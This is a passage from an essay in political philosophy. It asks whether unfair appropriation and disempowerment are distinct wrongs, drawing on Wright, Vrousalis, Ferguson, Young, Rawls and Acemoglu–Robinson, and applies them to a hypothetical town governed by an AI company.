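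**Whether it is worse not to be needed.** The economist Joan Robinson wrote in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that workers whom capitalists exploit are miserable, but that this is "nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all". Wright broadly agrees, saying in his lecture notes, *Class, Exploitation, Oppression* (2002), that workers would rather have an exploitative job than no job. But he doesn't think oppression without exploitation is always worse than exploitation. Slave owners hunted down slaves who escaped, whereas settlers were often glad to see Native Americans leave. People whom nobody needs are in danger mainly when they resist, because their opponents lose little by using force.

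Robinson's remark suggests that ending exploitation can leave people with less power, though it is about misery and doesn't show that exploitation is a lesser wrong or no wrong. Wright argues that exploited workers always have some power, because they are "conscious agents, not robots" and can decide how hard to work. Employers therefore have to pay for supervision or win workers' cooperation. In *Conceptual Foundations of Class Analysis*, he adds that people who oppress others without needing their labour have much less reason to seek their consent. An employer who replaces workers with robots stops exploiting those workers, but the workers also lose the power to slow down or strike. Their disempowerment increases as their exploitation decreases, which would be very hard to explain if the two were the same wrong.

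**The shmoo.** Wright's lecture notes also use the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that gives people the necessities of life for free. There are enough shmoos for everyone, so letting workers have them takes nothing away from employers. Employers in the story still want to get rid of the shmoos, because workers who have them no longer need to work hard. Wright infers that exploiters have an interest in limiting other people's choices, even when those choices don't directly harm the exploiters. Oppressors who don't need anyone's labour have no such interest, and he thinks they would welcome shmoos.

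Wright compares a universal basic income to a partial gift of shmoos. The comparison may help explain why some AI executives support a basic income, which many employers would once have feared. If AI does the work, its owners no longer need other people to be desperate enough to take a job. They may still resist the tax, because a basic income, unlike shmoos, has to be paid for. But even if they supported the income, that would not show that they were willing to share control.

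Suppose the company in the town trains its system on data from other AI systems and sells only to customers elsewhere. It no longer needs the residents as workers, customers or sources of data, and it pays them nothing. On Wright's account it doesn't exploit them. Their claim to 8 then depends on whether a fair share is a return for contributing or an equal share of what society owns. The mother's complaint about control doesn't depend on this, because the company still decides whether her daughter gets a school place. It would also now lose nothing if the family left town.

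## Is exploitation itself a form of domination?

The argument for two wrongs depends on the premise that people can exploit others without subordinating them, which Vrousalis rejects. On his view, to exploit people is to enrich yourself by dominating them. Every exploiter would then subordinate his victims, although someone could subordinate people without exploiting them. If the company in the town exploits its residents, the exploitation would be part of the wrong it does by dominating them, not a second wrong.

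### The person in the pit

Suppose a man with a rope finds a woman at the bottom of a pit. He could pull her out with almost no trouble to himself, but he offers to do it only if she signs a contract to work in his sweatshop, and she signs. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) considers this as clear a case of exploitation as any.

Vrousalis's argument that exploitation is a form of domination starts with the woman's need. She can get out only with the man's rope, and he can choose whether to throw it, so her vulnerability gives him power over her. (Villagers near a volcano are vulnerable too, but not to another person.) He then uses that power to profit from her work. Vrousalis holds that treating someone's need as an opportunity for profit is disrespectful, and that people dominate others when they disrespectfully take advantage of their power over them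 within a systematic relationship.

The step about disrespect is the most disputable, and Vrousalis says he can't prove it but appeals to examples such as the miners in Zola's *Germinal*. *How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis 2019) replaces this step with a claim about people's reasons. A doctor has power over her patient, but when things go well the patient takes the medicine because it will cure him. A slave, by contrast, works because his master has power over him. In the same way, the woman works for the man because he had the rope.

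The later version also adds a second passer-by. The first offers the woman $2 a day for the rest of her life and the second offers $1, so she could turn down either of them and still get out. She takes the $2, and Vrousalis thinks the first man exploits her even though she had another offer.

Roemer would look for an injustice in how the man came to have a rope and the woman didn't. But she may have started with as much as he did and decided not to buy cheap insurance against falling into pits. His offer would still seem exploitative, which is a serious problem for any theory that makes exploitation depend on an unjust distribution of property.

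### Whole and part

Domination doesn't always involve exploitation. Suppose a man owns two slaves. One produces more than she needs to live on, and he keeps the rest. The other produces just enough to keep herself alive, so he gains nothing from her work. On Vrousalis's account, he dominates both but exploits only the first.

In another example, a billionaire offers $1,000,000 to someone on an average income if she will sleep with him. Vrousalis measures economic exploitation in labour, so an exploiter has to receive more labour than he gives. An hour of average work in the United States comes to roughly $70, so $1,000,000 represents about 14,000 hours. Even if the billionaire receives the equivalent of 8 hours in return, he gives far more labour than he receives. He may dominate her, but he doesn't exploit her, unless perhaps he made his fortune by exploiting other people.

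If Vrousalis is right, raising the payment in the town from 2 to 8 would end any exploitation but leave the domination in place, while removing the company's power over residents would end both. That would be a reason to treat control as the more basic complaint.

But Vrousalis accepts that people can treat others unfairly without dominating them, so a complaint can be about shares alone. If the 60 in the voting town don't dominate the 40 they outvoted, he would have to say that they treated the 40 unfairly without exploiting them. The premise about exploitation would be false, but each of the 40 would still be 6 short, and the complaint still wouldn't be about power. His view changes which unfair shares we call exploitation, but it doesn't make every complaint about shares a complaint about control.

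Domination might even be a form of exploitation, rather than the reverse. Vrousalis reports a private comment from Veneziani that this could be so if exploitation means taking unfair advantage and disrespect is a kind of unfairness. Vrousalis replies that exploitation doesn't have to be unfair.

### How much power is enough?

Whether the pit case involves domination also depends on how domination is defined. Republicans such as Pettit would ask whether the man at the pit can interfere with the woman's choices at will. Perhaps he can't, since his offer gives her a new option and walking away would leave her where she was. Vrousalis doesn't use the republican definition, mainly because he thinks republicans haven't adequately explained what makes power arbitrary. He later invites readers to substitute whichever theory of domination they prefer, but on some theories the pit case might not be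 domination.

Vrousalis's own definition seems to require less power. In one of his examples, two neighbours own plots of land that give each of them a decent living without any work. One plot would yield far more if somebody worked it. Its owner offers his neighbour a slightly better living for working there twelve hours a day, and keeps most of the crop. Vrousalis thinks that if the neighbour agrees, the owner exploits him, and infers that employers could exploit people who have a substantial basic income.

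If so, the "universal high income" that Elon Musk predicts wouldn't rule out exploitation. But the neighbour could have refused and lived decently, so it is hard to see him as under the owner's power. Vrousalis answers that owning much more than someone else gives you economic power over them. He accepts that very rich capitalists could therefore dominate merely rich ones.

This makes his thesis easier to defend but less important. If domination requires the sort of power the company has over loans, jobs and school places, then some exploited people, like the neighbour, aren't dominated. If a large gap in wealth is enough, exploiters may always dominate their victims, but in a sense that has little to do with the mother's complaint, which isn't that the company is richer than she is.

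Vrousalis has a better argument about ordinary labour markets, where workers can leave any one employer. Three weak thugs might be able to overpower a man only if they act together. If one of them demands the man's money and runs off with all of it, he has dominated the man, even though he needed the other two there to do it. Similarly, a data labeller might be able to leave any one of ten platforms but be unable to earn a living without working for at least one of them. The platforms could then exploit her even while paying the competitive price, which Wertheimer's account doesn't allow.

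The comparison works only if the platforms have something like the thugs' combined power. Vrousalis says that a class can dominate people only if its members have common interests and some means of enforcing them, such as the state. Ten platforms competing for labellers might not meet that condition. His account may also be hard to extend to people who don't work for an AI company, such as its users. In *Exploitation and Domination in Application*, Barn (2023) finds the account compelling for capitalist employment but difficult to apply elsewhere, for example to surrogacy.

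### Arneson's fairness view

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, whether or not you have power over them. Suppose farmers take turns keeping watch at night, which protects the whole neighbourhood. Some residents refuse to take a turn or pay, because they know the others will keep watch anyway. According to Vrousalis, Arneson says these residents exploit the farmers, even though they have no power over them.

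A company that trains a model on writing that people put online for free is in a similar position. It benefits from their work and gives them nothing, although it had no power over them when they wrote.

Vrousalis replies that the free riders are unfair but not exploitative. He then changes the example so that those who keep watch live at the edge of the village, where bandits do most of their damage. The watchers can't safely stop, which gives the free riders power over them, and he calls only this version exploitation. Writers might be in this second position if they had to keep publishing online to find work. But both versions seem unfair, and Arneson can say that the second is worse without saying that only the second is exploitation.

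Vrousalis also objects that Arneson's view makes "exploitation" just another word for unfair treatment. Arneson could accept this. Having two words for the same wrong matters little when we are asking how many wrongs there are.

A more serious objection is that Arneson is too lenient towards people who take advantage of someone else's foolishness. His idea of fairness gives priority to the badly off, but less if they are responsible for their situation. In his version of Aesop's fable, Ant works all summer while Grasshopper idles. If they didn't interact, Ant's welfare in January would be 3 and Grasshopper's would be 2. Instead, Ant sells Grasshopper food at a very high price, and Ant ends up with 12 and Grasshopper with 3. Arneson sees nothing wrong with this, because Ant still has less than he deserves compared with Grasshopper.

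Vrousalis compares Ant to the man at the pit. He supposes that Ant has three options:

| | Ant's welfare | Grasshopper's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Hire Grasshopper on sweatshop terms | 11 | 1 |
| Give free shelter | 10 | 2 |

Even if Ant has no duty to help, it seems wrong to help on sweatshop terms when Ant would lose nothing by giving shelter for free. This is a good objection to Arneson's standard of fairness, which depends heavily on who worked in the summer. But someone could explain the case without mentioning domination, by saying that the sweatshop terms are unfair in themselves, no matter who worked in the summer.

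One of Arneson's examples seems to support the fairness view. The only surgeon in a remote region finds that a patient has a deadly cancer. She charges a modest price to operate, though he would have given her everything he owned. She makes her living from people's desperate need, but she doesn't seem to exploit them. Vrousalis agrees that this case differs from the pit, and says we would need to know more about the surgeon's and patient's circumstances to tell whether she dominates him. Yet she has much the same power over her patient as the man has over the woman in the pit. The obvious difference is the price, which suggests that unfairness is at least part of what makes exploitation wrong.

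Some views fall between defining exploitation as unfairness and defining it as domination. In *Are we all exploiters?* (2021), Benjamin Ferguson argues that if exploitation were only unfair dealing, it would be everywhere. He keeps unfairness as one condition and adds another about the exploiter's state of mind. *Exploitation as domination?* (Ferguson and Veneziani 2024) discusses Vrousalis's thesis, and Veneziani has written in *Analysis* that philosophers now largely assume exploitation requires more than a bad distribution. Philosophers can agree on that and still disagree about whether the additional element is domination.

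### What consent can waive

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that unfairness isn't enough to make exploitation wrong. He assumes that an unfair deal is *pro tanto* wrong, so a worker who gets an unfair offer has a claim to a better one. But people can waive claims by consenting, which is why a boxing match isn't an assault. Ferguson concludes that if the worker validly consents to an unfair wage, she waives her claim and her employer doesn't wrong her.

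The argument works only if people can waive this particular claim. According to one theory of rights, they always can, because having a right means being able to demand or waive its enforcement. According to another, rights protect people's interests, and it might be in a worker's interest not to be able to waive fair pay. Workers can't sign away the minimum wage, for example.

Ferguson replies by comparing a fair job, an unfair job and no job. If the worker's interests gave her an unwaivable right against the unfair job, they should also give her a right against being left with no job, which is worse for her. But employers don't usually have a duty to hire anyone. This reply leaves out one reason for a minimum wage, which is that if one worker can accept less, others may have to accept less too. Ferguson treats such effects on third parties as a separate matter.

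Ferguson also appeals to what people already accept. He once wanted to get rid of an old smartwatch worth about $75, thought of selling it to his neighbour for $20, and finally gave it to her. Nobody would say she wronged him by accepting it. If he could permissibly sell the watch for $75 or give it away, it would be odd if he couldn't permissibly sell it for $20.

One could object that he wanted to do his neighbour a favour, whereas a badly paid worker would gladly take more. Ferguson answers that whether the neighbour wronged him would then depend on what he would secretly have accepted, which she may have no way of knowing. That is a fair point about the watch example, but it is less convincing when an employer knows that his workers aren't doing him a favour.

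If Ferguson is right, exploitation is wrongful only if the victim's consent is invalid. Consent can be invalidated by fraud, by pressure that keeps someone from thinking clearly, or by coercion, by which he means a threat to do something impermissible. The lie or the threat is then the main wrong. It lets the exploiter obtain the unfair price and prevents the victim's agreement from making that price permissible.

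In the pit case, the man presumably has a duty to rescue the woman, so threatening to leave her there is coercion. A factory owner who threatens to hire someone else usually isn't coercing anybody, even if the worker's alternative is picking rags. Ferguson allows, though, that some alternatives may be bad enough to create a duty to help. Saying that all sweatshop owners have a duty to hire would seem to imply that companies that create no jobs in poor countries act worse than those that run sweatshops there.

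Vrousalis doesn't think a lack of consent explains exploitation. In his 2018 survey, he describes Charlotte, who gives away everything she has to impress Werther. Werther doesn't love her, but he enjoys the attention and accepts the gifts. Vrousalis says Werther exploits her even though she gives free, rational and informed consent. Ferguson could agree that this is exploitation but deny that it wrongs her.

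Consent may also excuse a low price more easily than it removes domination. Suppose identical twins with equal bargaining power freely agree to toss a coin, and the loser becomes the winner's slave for life. Vrousalis uses this example to show that domination can begin without any injustice in what people own. It also suggests that a person can waive her claim to a fair price more easily than her claim not to be someone's slave. That would be surprising if the claim to a fair price were only part of the claim not to be a slave.

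### People who never agreed to AI's terms

Ferguson's argument gives AI companies no defence against people who never agreed to anything. If a company used a novelist's book without asking, she has not waived any claim she had to fair payment. She would have to show that she had such a claim, but not that anyone lied to her or threatened her. Ferguson calls it theft of labour when workers never even assent, and the novelist's complaint may likewise be one of theft.

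A user who ticked a box without reading the terms agreed to something, but whether her consent was valid might depend on whether the company misled her about what it would do with her data, and whether she would have refused if she had known. A labeller who knew she would be watching violent videos for $2 an hour may have given valid consent, provided the company had no duty to offer her anything better. A labeller whose recruiter told her the job was translation did not give valid consent.

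Now suppose the town's residents handed over their data because the company required it for every loan and school place. If the company had no right to keep a child out of school because her parents refused, it coerced them. The residents' complaint about payment then depends on the company's control of the town, much as Vrousalis would expect. The company needed no power over the novelist to copy her book, so her complaint doesn't depend on that kind of control.

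Having a say in a decision also isn't the same as consenting to its outcome. The 40 residents who lost the vote had a say, but they didn't agree to receive 2 each, so they waived nothing. Similarly, a public vote on how to share the gains from AI wouldn't by itself remove the complaints of the people who were outvoted.

Ferguson limits his argument to single transactions between an identifiable exploiter and an identifiable victim, so it doesn't straightforwardly apply to accounts like Roemer's, which concern distribution across a whole economy. If each author in the million-books example had knowingly accepted $1, perhaps the company would have wronged none of them individually, but the authors as a group might still have a claim to more.

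### Ratings of mug sales

In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public what they count as exploitation. The participants gave more than 23,000 ratings of short scenarios about buying and selling mugs. According to the study's public registration, *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson, 2022), there were 31 scenarios. Each participant saw at least 10 and rated how exploitative each was from 0 ("not at all exploitative") to 100 ("maximally exploitative").

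The scenarios varied in whether one side gained more and whether one side had power over the other. Some also involved bad luck, unmet basic needs, disrespect or power that came from an injustice. When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of people saw no exploitation. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised ratings of exploitation, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. The study's summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

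Philosophers put slightly more weight on power, and the public put more on unequal gains and disrespect, but the two groups largely agreed. Purely distributive accounts and Vrousalis's domination account therefore both seem too narrow to describe how people use the word "exploitation". Ferguson and colleagues favour accounts that combine distribution and domination.

The combined effect may partly come from the rating scale. As a hypothetical example, if people didn't move the slider above 0 until their concern passed 20, and inequality and power each produced a concern of 30, each alone would get a rating of 10. Together they would produce a concern of 60 and a rating of 40, which is twice the sum of the separate ratings, even though the concerns only added up. Something like this is possible because so many people gave the equal scenarios the lowest answer.

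Even a precise finding about how people use the word "exploitation" wouldn't settle whether there is one wrong or two. Participants rated how exploitative a sale was, not whether it was wrong or why. Their ratings would fit either a single wrong that gets worse when both factors are present or two wrongs that people call by one name. The results can still show that a philosopher is wrong about what everyone means by "exploitation".

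*The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (Jacobin, 2026) reports that people on the left and right largely agree that exploitation is an unjust use of power to gain at someone else's expense. The researchers call this a vindication of the left's structural critique of economic relations. But applying the definition requires deciding what is unjust. A Marxist and a libertarian could give every mug scenario the same rating and still disagree about whether Amazon exploits its drivers, because they disagree about whether Amazon's power over the drivers is unjust.

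## Is a say just one more good to be shared?

Vrousalis explains exploitation in terms of domination. One could also reverse this and treat the complaint about control as a complaint about shares. One could argue that power is a good like income, so a company that decides everything has simply kept too much of it. Or one could argue that a say has no value of its own, and that people need one only because it helps them get better incomes, jobs and schools.

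### Power on Rawls's list

The political philosopher John Rawls thought a theory of justice needed a public way to compare how well off people are. He didn't want to measure happiness, so he compared people's shares of *primary goods*, the things they need as free and equal citizens whatever else they want from life. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Primary goods, social*, give five kinds:

- basic liberties, including political liberties
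- free movement and free choice of occupation
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, such as public recognition that citizens have equal rights

A say falls under two of these goods. A citizen's vote is a political liberty, while the company's control of the criteria looks more like a power of office, since Rawls meant that category to include positions in the main economic institutions as well as political ones.

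Rawls didn't allow a society to trade basic liberties for income, so on his view a larger payment can't make up for a lost vote. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his *difference principle* covers inequalities in powers of office together with those in income and wealth. It permits these inequalities only if they leave the least advantaged better off than any alternative would. Applying it requires combining these goods into one index.

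Suppose a say over the system is worth 2 units of income on that index. Residents who get 8 units of income and a say would score 10. If the company could pay them 11 by deciding everything alone, the principle would favour letting it do so. But if a say is worth 4, the residents with a say would score 12, and the principle would favour giving them one. This would reduce a say to one more good to be shared, because enough money would make up for not having it. But the verdict depends on the exchange rate between a say and income, which the principle doesn't supply. In the simplest version, Rawls identified the least advantaged by income and wealth alone, so a well-paid mother with no power over her daughter's schooling wouldn't be among them.

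If we refuse to set an exchange rate between having a say and receiving a share of the gains, the residents have a separate claim to each. We can still call both complaints "unfair shares", but they remain two different complaints.

### Young's objection

Young argues in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* that theories like Rawls's picture justice as people dividing a stock of goods and comparing their portions. This works fairly well for income, but she thinks philosophers who extend it to power treat a relation between people as if it were a thing each person has.

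The company's power over school places shows what she means. It has that power because head teachers turn away the children its system rejects, and parents and the council accept this. If the head teachers stopped, the company would lose its power even though nobody had taken its place. Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, similarly describes modern domination as working through many people who carry out one another's decisions.

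Young also distinguishes property from the rules that define what owners may do. Suppose the company gave each resident 1 percent of its stock. The shares would be equal, but we still wouldn't know whether a share carried a vote on who gets into the school.

In one of Young's examples, a major employer in an Ohio city announces that it will close its plant. Residents snicker at talk of compensation and say that no private party should have the right to wreck the local economy, with or without payment. This is close to the mother's complaint, although people might also snicker because they expect the compensation to be small. Another example has less to do with having a say. Clerical workers object to typing numbers at a monitored speed all day, and Young says they would still object if they earned $30,000 a year. They want better work, and a vote would help them only if they used it to get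 that.

A defender of the list could answer that a relation can still be shared out well or badly, since one vote per person is an equal distribution of something. Feminist writers have themselves understood power as a resource to redistribute, as domination and as empowerment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*.

But people with equal power can stand in very different relations to each other. Suppose the town's 100 residents live in a circle, each with one child, and each alone decides where the child of the neighbour to her left goes to school. They have equal power, since each controls one school place. They would also have equal power if all 100 voted on shared criteria. But in the circle, every parent depends on one neighbour's whim, and having the same power over someone else is little comfort.

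The defender could say that people should have equal shares of protection from other people's whims, and that nobody in the circle has enough of it. That is a reasonable answer, but it keeps the language of shares while adopting Pettit's explanation of the wrong, that one person is in another's power.

Resources do give people some power, though. In *Distribution and Disruption*, Jenkins (2015) argues that Young dismisses this too quickly, and that an unconditional basic income would help people resist. Someone with a secure income can refuse a bad job or support a strike. It's less clear how a basic income would help the mother whose daughter didn't get the school place, since she has no offer to refuse.

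### Exploitation, marginalisation and powerlessness

Young lists five kinds of oppression because she thinks no single definition covers them all. She counts a group as oppressed if it suffers any one of them. Three mostly concern work. The other two, violence and cultural imperialism (treating the dominant group's outlook as the norm), are less relevant to the town.

| | Who suffers it | What a good income could leave in place |
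|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | People whose work steadily adds to another group's wealth and power | The institutions that transfer the benefits of their work |
| Marginalisation | People the economy can't or won't employ | Uselessness, boredom and dependence on officials |
| Powerlessness | People who take orders and rarely give any | Little control over their work, and little respect |

These can occur separately in AI companies too. A well-paid engineer may help to make the owners rich, which could count as exploitation, but she has a good deal of control over her own work. A badly paid data labeller probably has neither money nor control. An office worker who lost his job to AI and lives on a generous state payment may be marginalised, although he is not exploited. Young points out that many old people have enough money to live comfortably but are still oppressed in this way.

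Part of that worker's complaint is about having a say. Young objects that people who depend on welfare often live under officials who can treat them arbitrarily, and she thinks dependent people should take part in decisions. But she also thinks they need useful things to do, which a vote wouldn't provide, and she suggests public works or collectives.

Young's categories therefore support the idea that there are several wrongs, but they don't divide neatly into wrongs about shares and wrongs about say. She thinks exploitation itself involves power. If a government redistributed goods but left the institutions alone, she argues, those institutions would keep transferring benefits from one group to another and recreate the inequality. She wouldn't accept that paying each resident 8 had ended exploitation if the process that left them with 2 continued.

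### When everyone loses equally

Suppose AI reduces every resident's power over her own affairs by the same amount, say from 10 to 4 on some scale, and nobody gains the power they lose. If unfairness means that some people have less than others, nobody has an unfair share. Theories of distribution seem unable to handle this case.

However, the same is true of money. If a flood destroyed 6 of each resident's 8 units of money, they would all be poorer, but no one would have an unfair share. The example shows that people can lose a lot of any good without unfairness between them.

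Rawls can also object to the equal loss, because he compares possible arrangements as well as people. If different rules would have let everyone keep 10, the rules that left them with 4 were not the best available for the least advantaged. A defender could instead say that each person has a claim to at least 6, however much other people have. Either reply gives the residents a complaint, but the complaint is no longer that somebody else has their share.

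A loss that benefits nobody fits Young's five faces of oppression no better than it fits her definition of structural injustice, because she says every oppressed group has a corresponding privileged group. She also says most people in countries like the United States lack significant power, since they rarely take part in the decisions that affect their lives. But she reserves "powerlessness", one of the five faces, for people who have no authority over others, even in carrying out someone else's decisions. Young does count domination as a second kind of injustice, which leaves her some room to object to such a loss.

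### Arneson's case for results

The other version of the reduction leaves power off the list of goods and judges it only by its outcomes. Philosophers can defend democracy by its outcomes or by values in the method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Arneson defends it only by its outcomes, and *Democratic Collective Decision Making* says Mill did too. *Democratic Collective Decision Making* rejects both their views and argues that democracy is an intrinsically just procedure.

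One argument for a basic right to a say is that people are equals, so nobody should rule the rest. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* summarises Arneson's reply, from his 2004 essay *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just*. People may be equal in some ways, but they differ greatly in how much they care about politics and how well they work out what justice requires and carry it out. Given those differences, he thinks only good effects can justify giving everyone a say. For example, it may stop a corrupt elite from abusing its power. One could add that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and it isn't obvious that anyone has a basic right to such power.

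The point about skill is less persuasive than it first seems, because the school, unlike your garden, belongs to the whole town. A better gardener than you has no authority over your garden, but a parent who votes for bad criteria can hurt other people's children, so it's reasonable to care how well the decision goes.

In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg imagines a green, socialist "Confucian meritocracy" that does more than any democracy to solve environmental problems, fight racism and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, while the elected US Congress stays gridlocked. He asks what we could then say for democracy. Someone who values democracy only for its results would have to say very little, or doubt that the meritocracy could last.

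A harder problem is that people disagree about which results are good. Suppose half the town thinks school places should go to the children who live nearest, and the other half wants a lottery. The company can't simply choose the criteria with the best results, because the two halves disagree about which results are best. Some philosophers conclude that everyone should have a say. Arneson can reply that disagreement doesn't show there is no right answer, and that people disagree about voting rules too. But if the company picks the lottery, it has imposed its own view on a question where people could reasonably take either side. Some philosophers therefore value democracy only for its results when disagreements about justice are shallow, but also for its own sake when they are deep.

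Good results may also not be enough to make a decision binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can think democracy is the best system and still deny that people have a duty to obey its decisions. Similarly, the mother could admit that the company's criteria are the best available but still deny that she has any duty to accept its ruling.

### What people pay to keep control

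If people wanted control only for what it brings, they wouldn't accept less money to keep it. Economists have tested this.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants choose between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid if a partner did. Participants separately estimated how likely they and their partner were to answer correctly. Based on those estimates, people who only wanted to maximize their earnings would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time. Participants actually did so 64.9 percent of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to bet on themselves, or between $0.80 and $1.50 on a bet worth $10.

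The separate estimates matter because people often overrate themselves. In the 2012 version of *The Control Premium*, participants chose control 20 percent more often than people with accurate beliefs would have if they cared only about money. Overconfidence explained some of this difference, but only a wish for control could explain 34 percent of it.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a different method, in which participants could keep the right to make a decision or hand it to a partner. Each choice amounted to a lottery with some chance of a payment. The researchers found pairs of lotteries that a participant found equally attractive when she decided in one and her partner decided in the other. They then asked what each lottery was worth to her in cash when no decision came with it. If she valued the partner's lottery at $11 and her own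 at $10, the right to decide must have been worth $1 to her. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond the benefits they brought.

Later experiments have found similar effects, though their size varies. In one, participants valued control at 9 to 32 percent more than it was worth to them in money. Their stated reasons suggested they overestimated the benefit of keeping their options open, so part of the premium might come from misjudging the results. In another experiment, teams made the decision. Teams that agreed easily often put almost no extra value on control, while teams that argued put a very high value on it.

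*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people were unwilling to rely on algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have some small effect on the result. A company could take advantage of this by letting parents adjust their child's score by one point out of 100. The parents might feel much better about the system without having any real influence over school places.

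### Wanting control and having a claim to it

These experiments are evidence that people want control for more than the money, but much weaker evidence that anyone has a moral claim to a vote.

The participants mostly chose whether to control their own payoffs, whereas a vote gives each person a small part in controlling everyone's. If 100 other people each tossed a coin to decide how to vote, one more person's vote would break a tie only about 8 percent of the time. We can't assume that someone who pays 10 percent to run her own bet would pay close to that for a vote. The review of authorship experiments also cites work by Neri and Rommeswinkel, who found that people dislike having others affect their payoffs. Someone who mainly wants to avoid that might rather have a private right of appeal than a vote in a town meeting, where 99 other people also affect the outcome.

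Wanting something also doesn't give a person a claim to it. Nozick's suitors might have paid a good deal for a vote on whom the woman married. A resident who wouldn't pay a penny to vote still has the right to, just as someone who never writes letters still has a claim against others reading his post.

The results even give some support to the view that control is one more good, since participants gave it up for enough money, much as they might accept a longer commute for better pay. But this doesn't settle the matter either, because people can also waive a moral claim for money. The experiments measured how much participants wanted control, not whether anyone could rightly take it from them without asking.

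### What Arneson's view implies for the paid town

Putting power on Rawls's list reduces the complaint about control to a complaint about shares only if someone specifies how much money makes up for having no say. Otherwise, a resident with 8 and no say still has an unmet claim. Arneson's version is a more complete reduction, and Young's objection doesn't refute it, because his version doesn't treat power as something people should have in equal amounts.

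His view also allows for more complaints in the paid town than it might seem to. Suppose the system wrongly refuses three children a year, and a right of appeal would correct two of these refusals. A defender of Arneson's view can say that residents should have this right because it would give two more children the school places they should have had. In practice, residents know things the company doesn't, and companies that answer to nobody often get worse. So he could support appeals, published criteria and perhaps a vote for the sake of better results.

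If the company found the same mistakes by itself and its criteria were as good as any the town would have chosen, he would have to tell the mother that her only remaining complaint was the risk that things might change. He would also have to say that the company never needed the residents' agreement to take over these decisions, as long as it made them at least as well. But she could accept the company's whole record and still object that nobody had asked her.

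## Whether a fair share can last without a say

The mother in the paid town may have a complaint about control even if the money never stops, but she may also wonder whether it will stop. That is a causal question. Answering it won't settle whether disempowerment and unfair appropriation are distinct wrongs, but it does affect what people should ask for. An earlier version of the town removed the worry by putting the money in a trust the company couldn't touch. Without the trust, residents need to know why a company that answers to nobody would keep paying them.

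### Why elites gave poorer people the vote

In 1832, 1867 and 1884, the British elite gave the vote to more men who might use it to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite did so mainly because they feared a revolution. Paying the poor to stay quiet would have cost less in the long run, but the poor had no reason to trust a promise of future payments, because the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise binding by letting poorer people set the taxes themselves.

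In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a threat of revolution comes each year with probability *q*, whatever happened the year before. The elite see whether there is a threat, then either grant the vote or decide how much to pay the poor. If the poor think they could do better by revolting, they revolt. In a year without a threat, the elite pay nothing.

Suppose the company in the town pays each resident 8 in years of threat and nothing in other years. If *q* is the chance of a threat in any year, this averages 8*q* a year, which is 4 if a threat comes every other year (*q* = 0.5) but only 0.4 if one comes every twenty years (*q* = 0.05). A vote on the payment would be worth 8 every year, assuming that residents can't take more than 8 without driving the company away. The model puts a similar limit on taxes.

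Whether residents accept the promise depends on what they could get by revolting. Suppose they could seize the system, but the fighting would destroy half the surplus and leave them with 5 each a year. Suppose also that they value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, so 1 a year forever, starting now, is worth 10 today. Revolt is then worth 50 to each resident, and the vote is worth 80. In a year of threat, the promise is worth 8 paid at once plus 72*q* for all later years.

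| Chance of a threat each year (*q*) | Average payment per year | Value of the promise in a year of threat | Value of revolt | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 58.4 | 50 | Pays when residents threaten revolt |
| 0.5 | 4 | 44 | 50 | Grants the vote when a threat comes |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 50 | Grants the vote, after about 20 years on average |
| 0 | 0 | No such year comes | No chance to revolt | Neither pays nor grants the vote |

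The model implies, oddly, that people are less likely to get the vote if they threaten revolt very often. Frequent threats let them count on future payments, so payments are enough to keep them quiet. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state well before it became a full democracy.

The dividing line, at a *q* of about 0.58 in this example, is less precise than it looks because it rests on the assumption that residents who take the money expect only more money later. If they expected the company to grant a vote at the next threat, they might accept payment now, and the company could put off the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have posted a correction to their paper. The basic point about promises doesn't depend on exactly where the line falls.

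The bottom row of the table matters most for AI. If people can never threaten the elite, the elite in the model has no reason to grant them a vote, so demanding one won't solve the problem that payments alone don't last. A vote can make people's share last only if they can threaten the elite at least temporarily, because that threat is what gives the elite a reason to grant it.

### How well the history fits

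In England and Wales, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), rose to 0.627 in 1871 and fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson say that the growing number of skilled workers also reduced inequality, so extending the vote was not the only cause.

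They also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, as wanting to "prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that their quotation combines remarks from different occasions. He argues that Grey used "revolution" to mean a drastic change to the electoral system, including universal suffrage, not an uprising. If so, the quotation doesn't support the theory, although the riots of the period still might.

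*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) tests the model more directly, using Russia's reforms of the 1860s. It found that peasants got less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent, an odd result that the model predicts and many rival theories don't. But the later pattern of redistribution didn't fit the idea that representation works by making a promise binding. The Russian evidence therefore gives more support to the claim about when elites share power than to the claim about what sharing it achieves.

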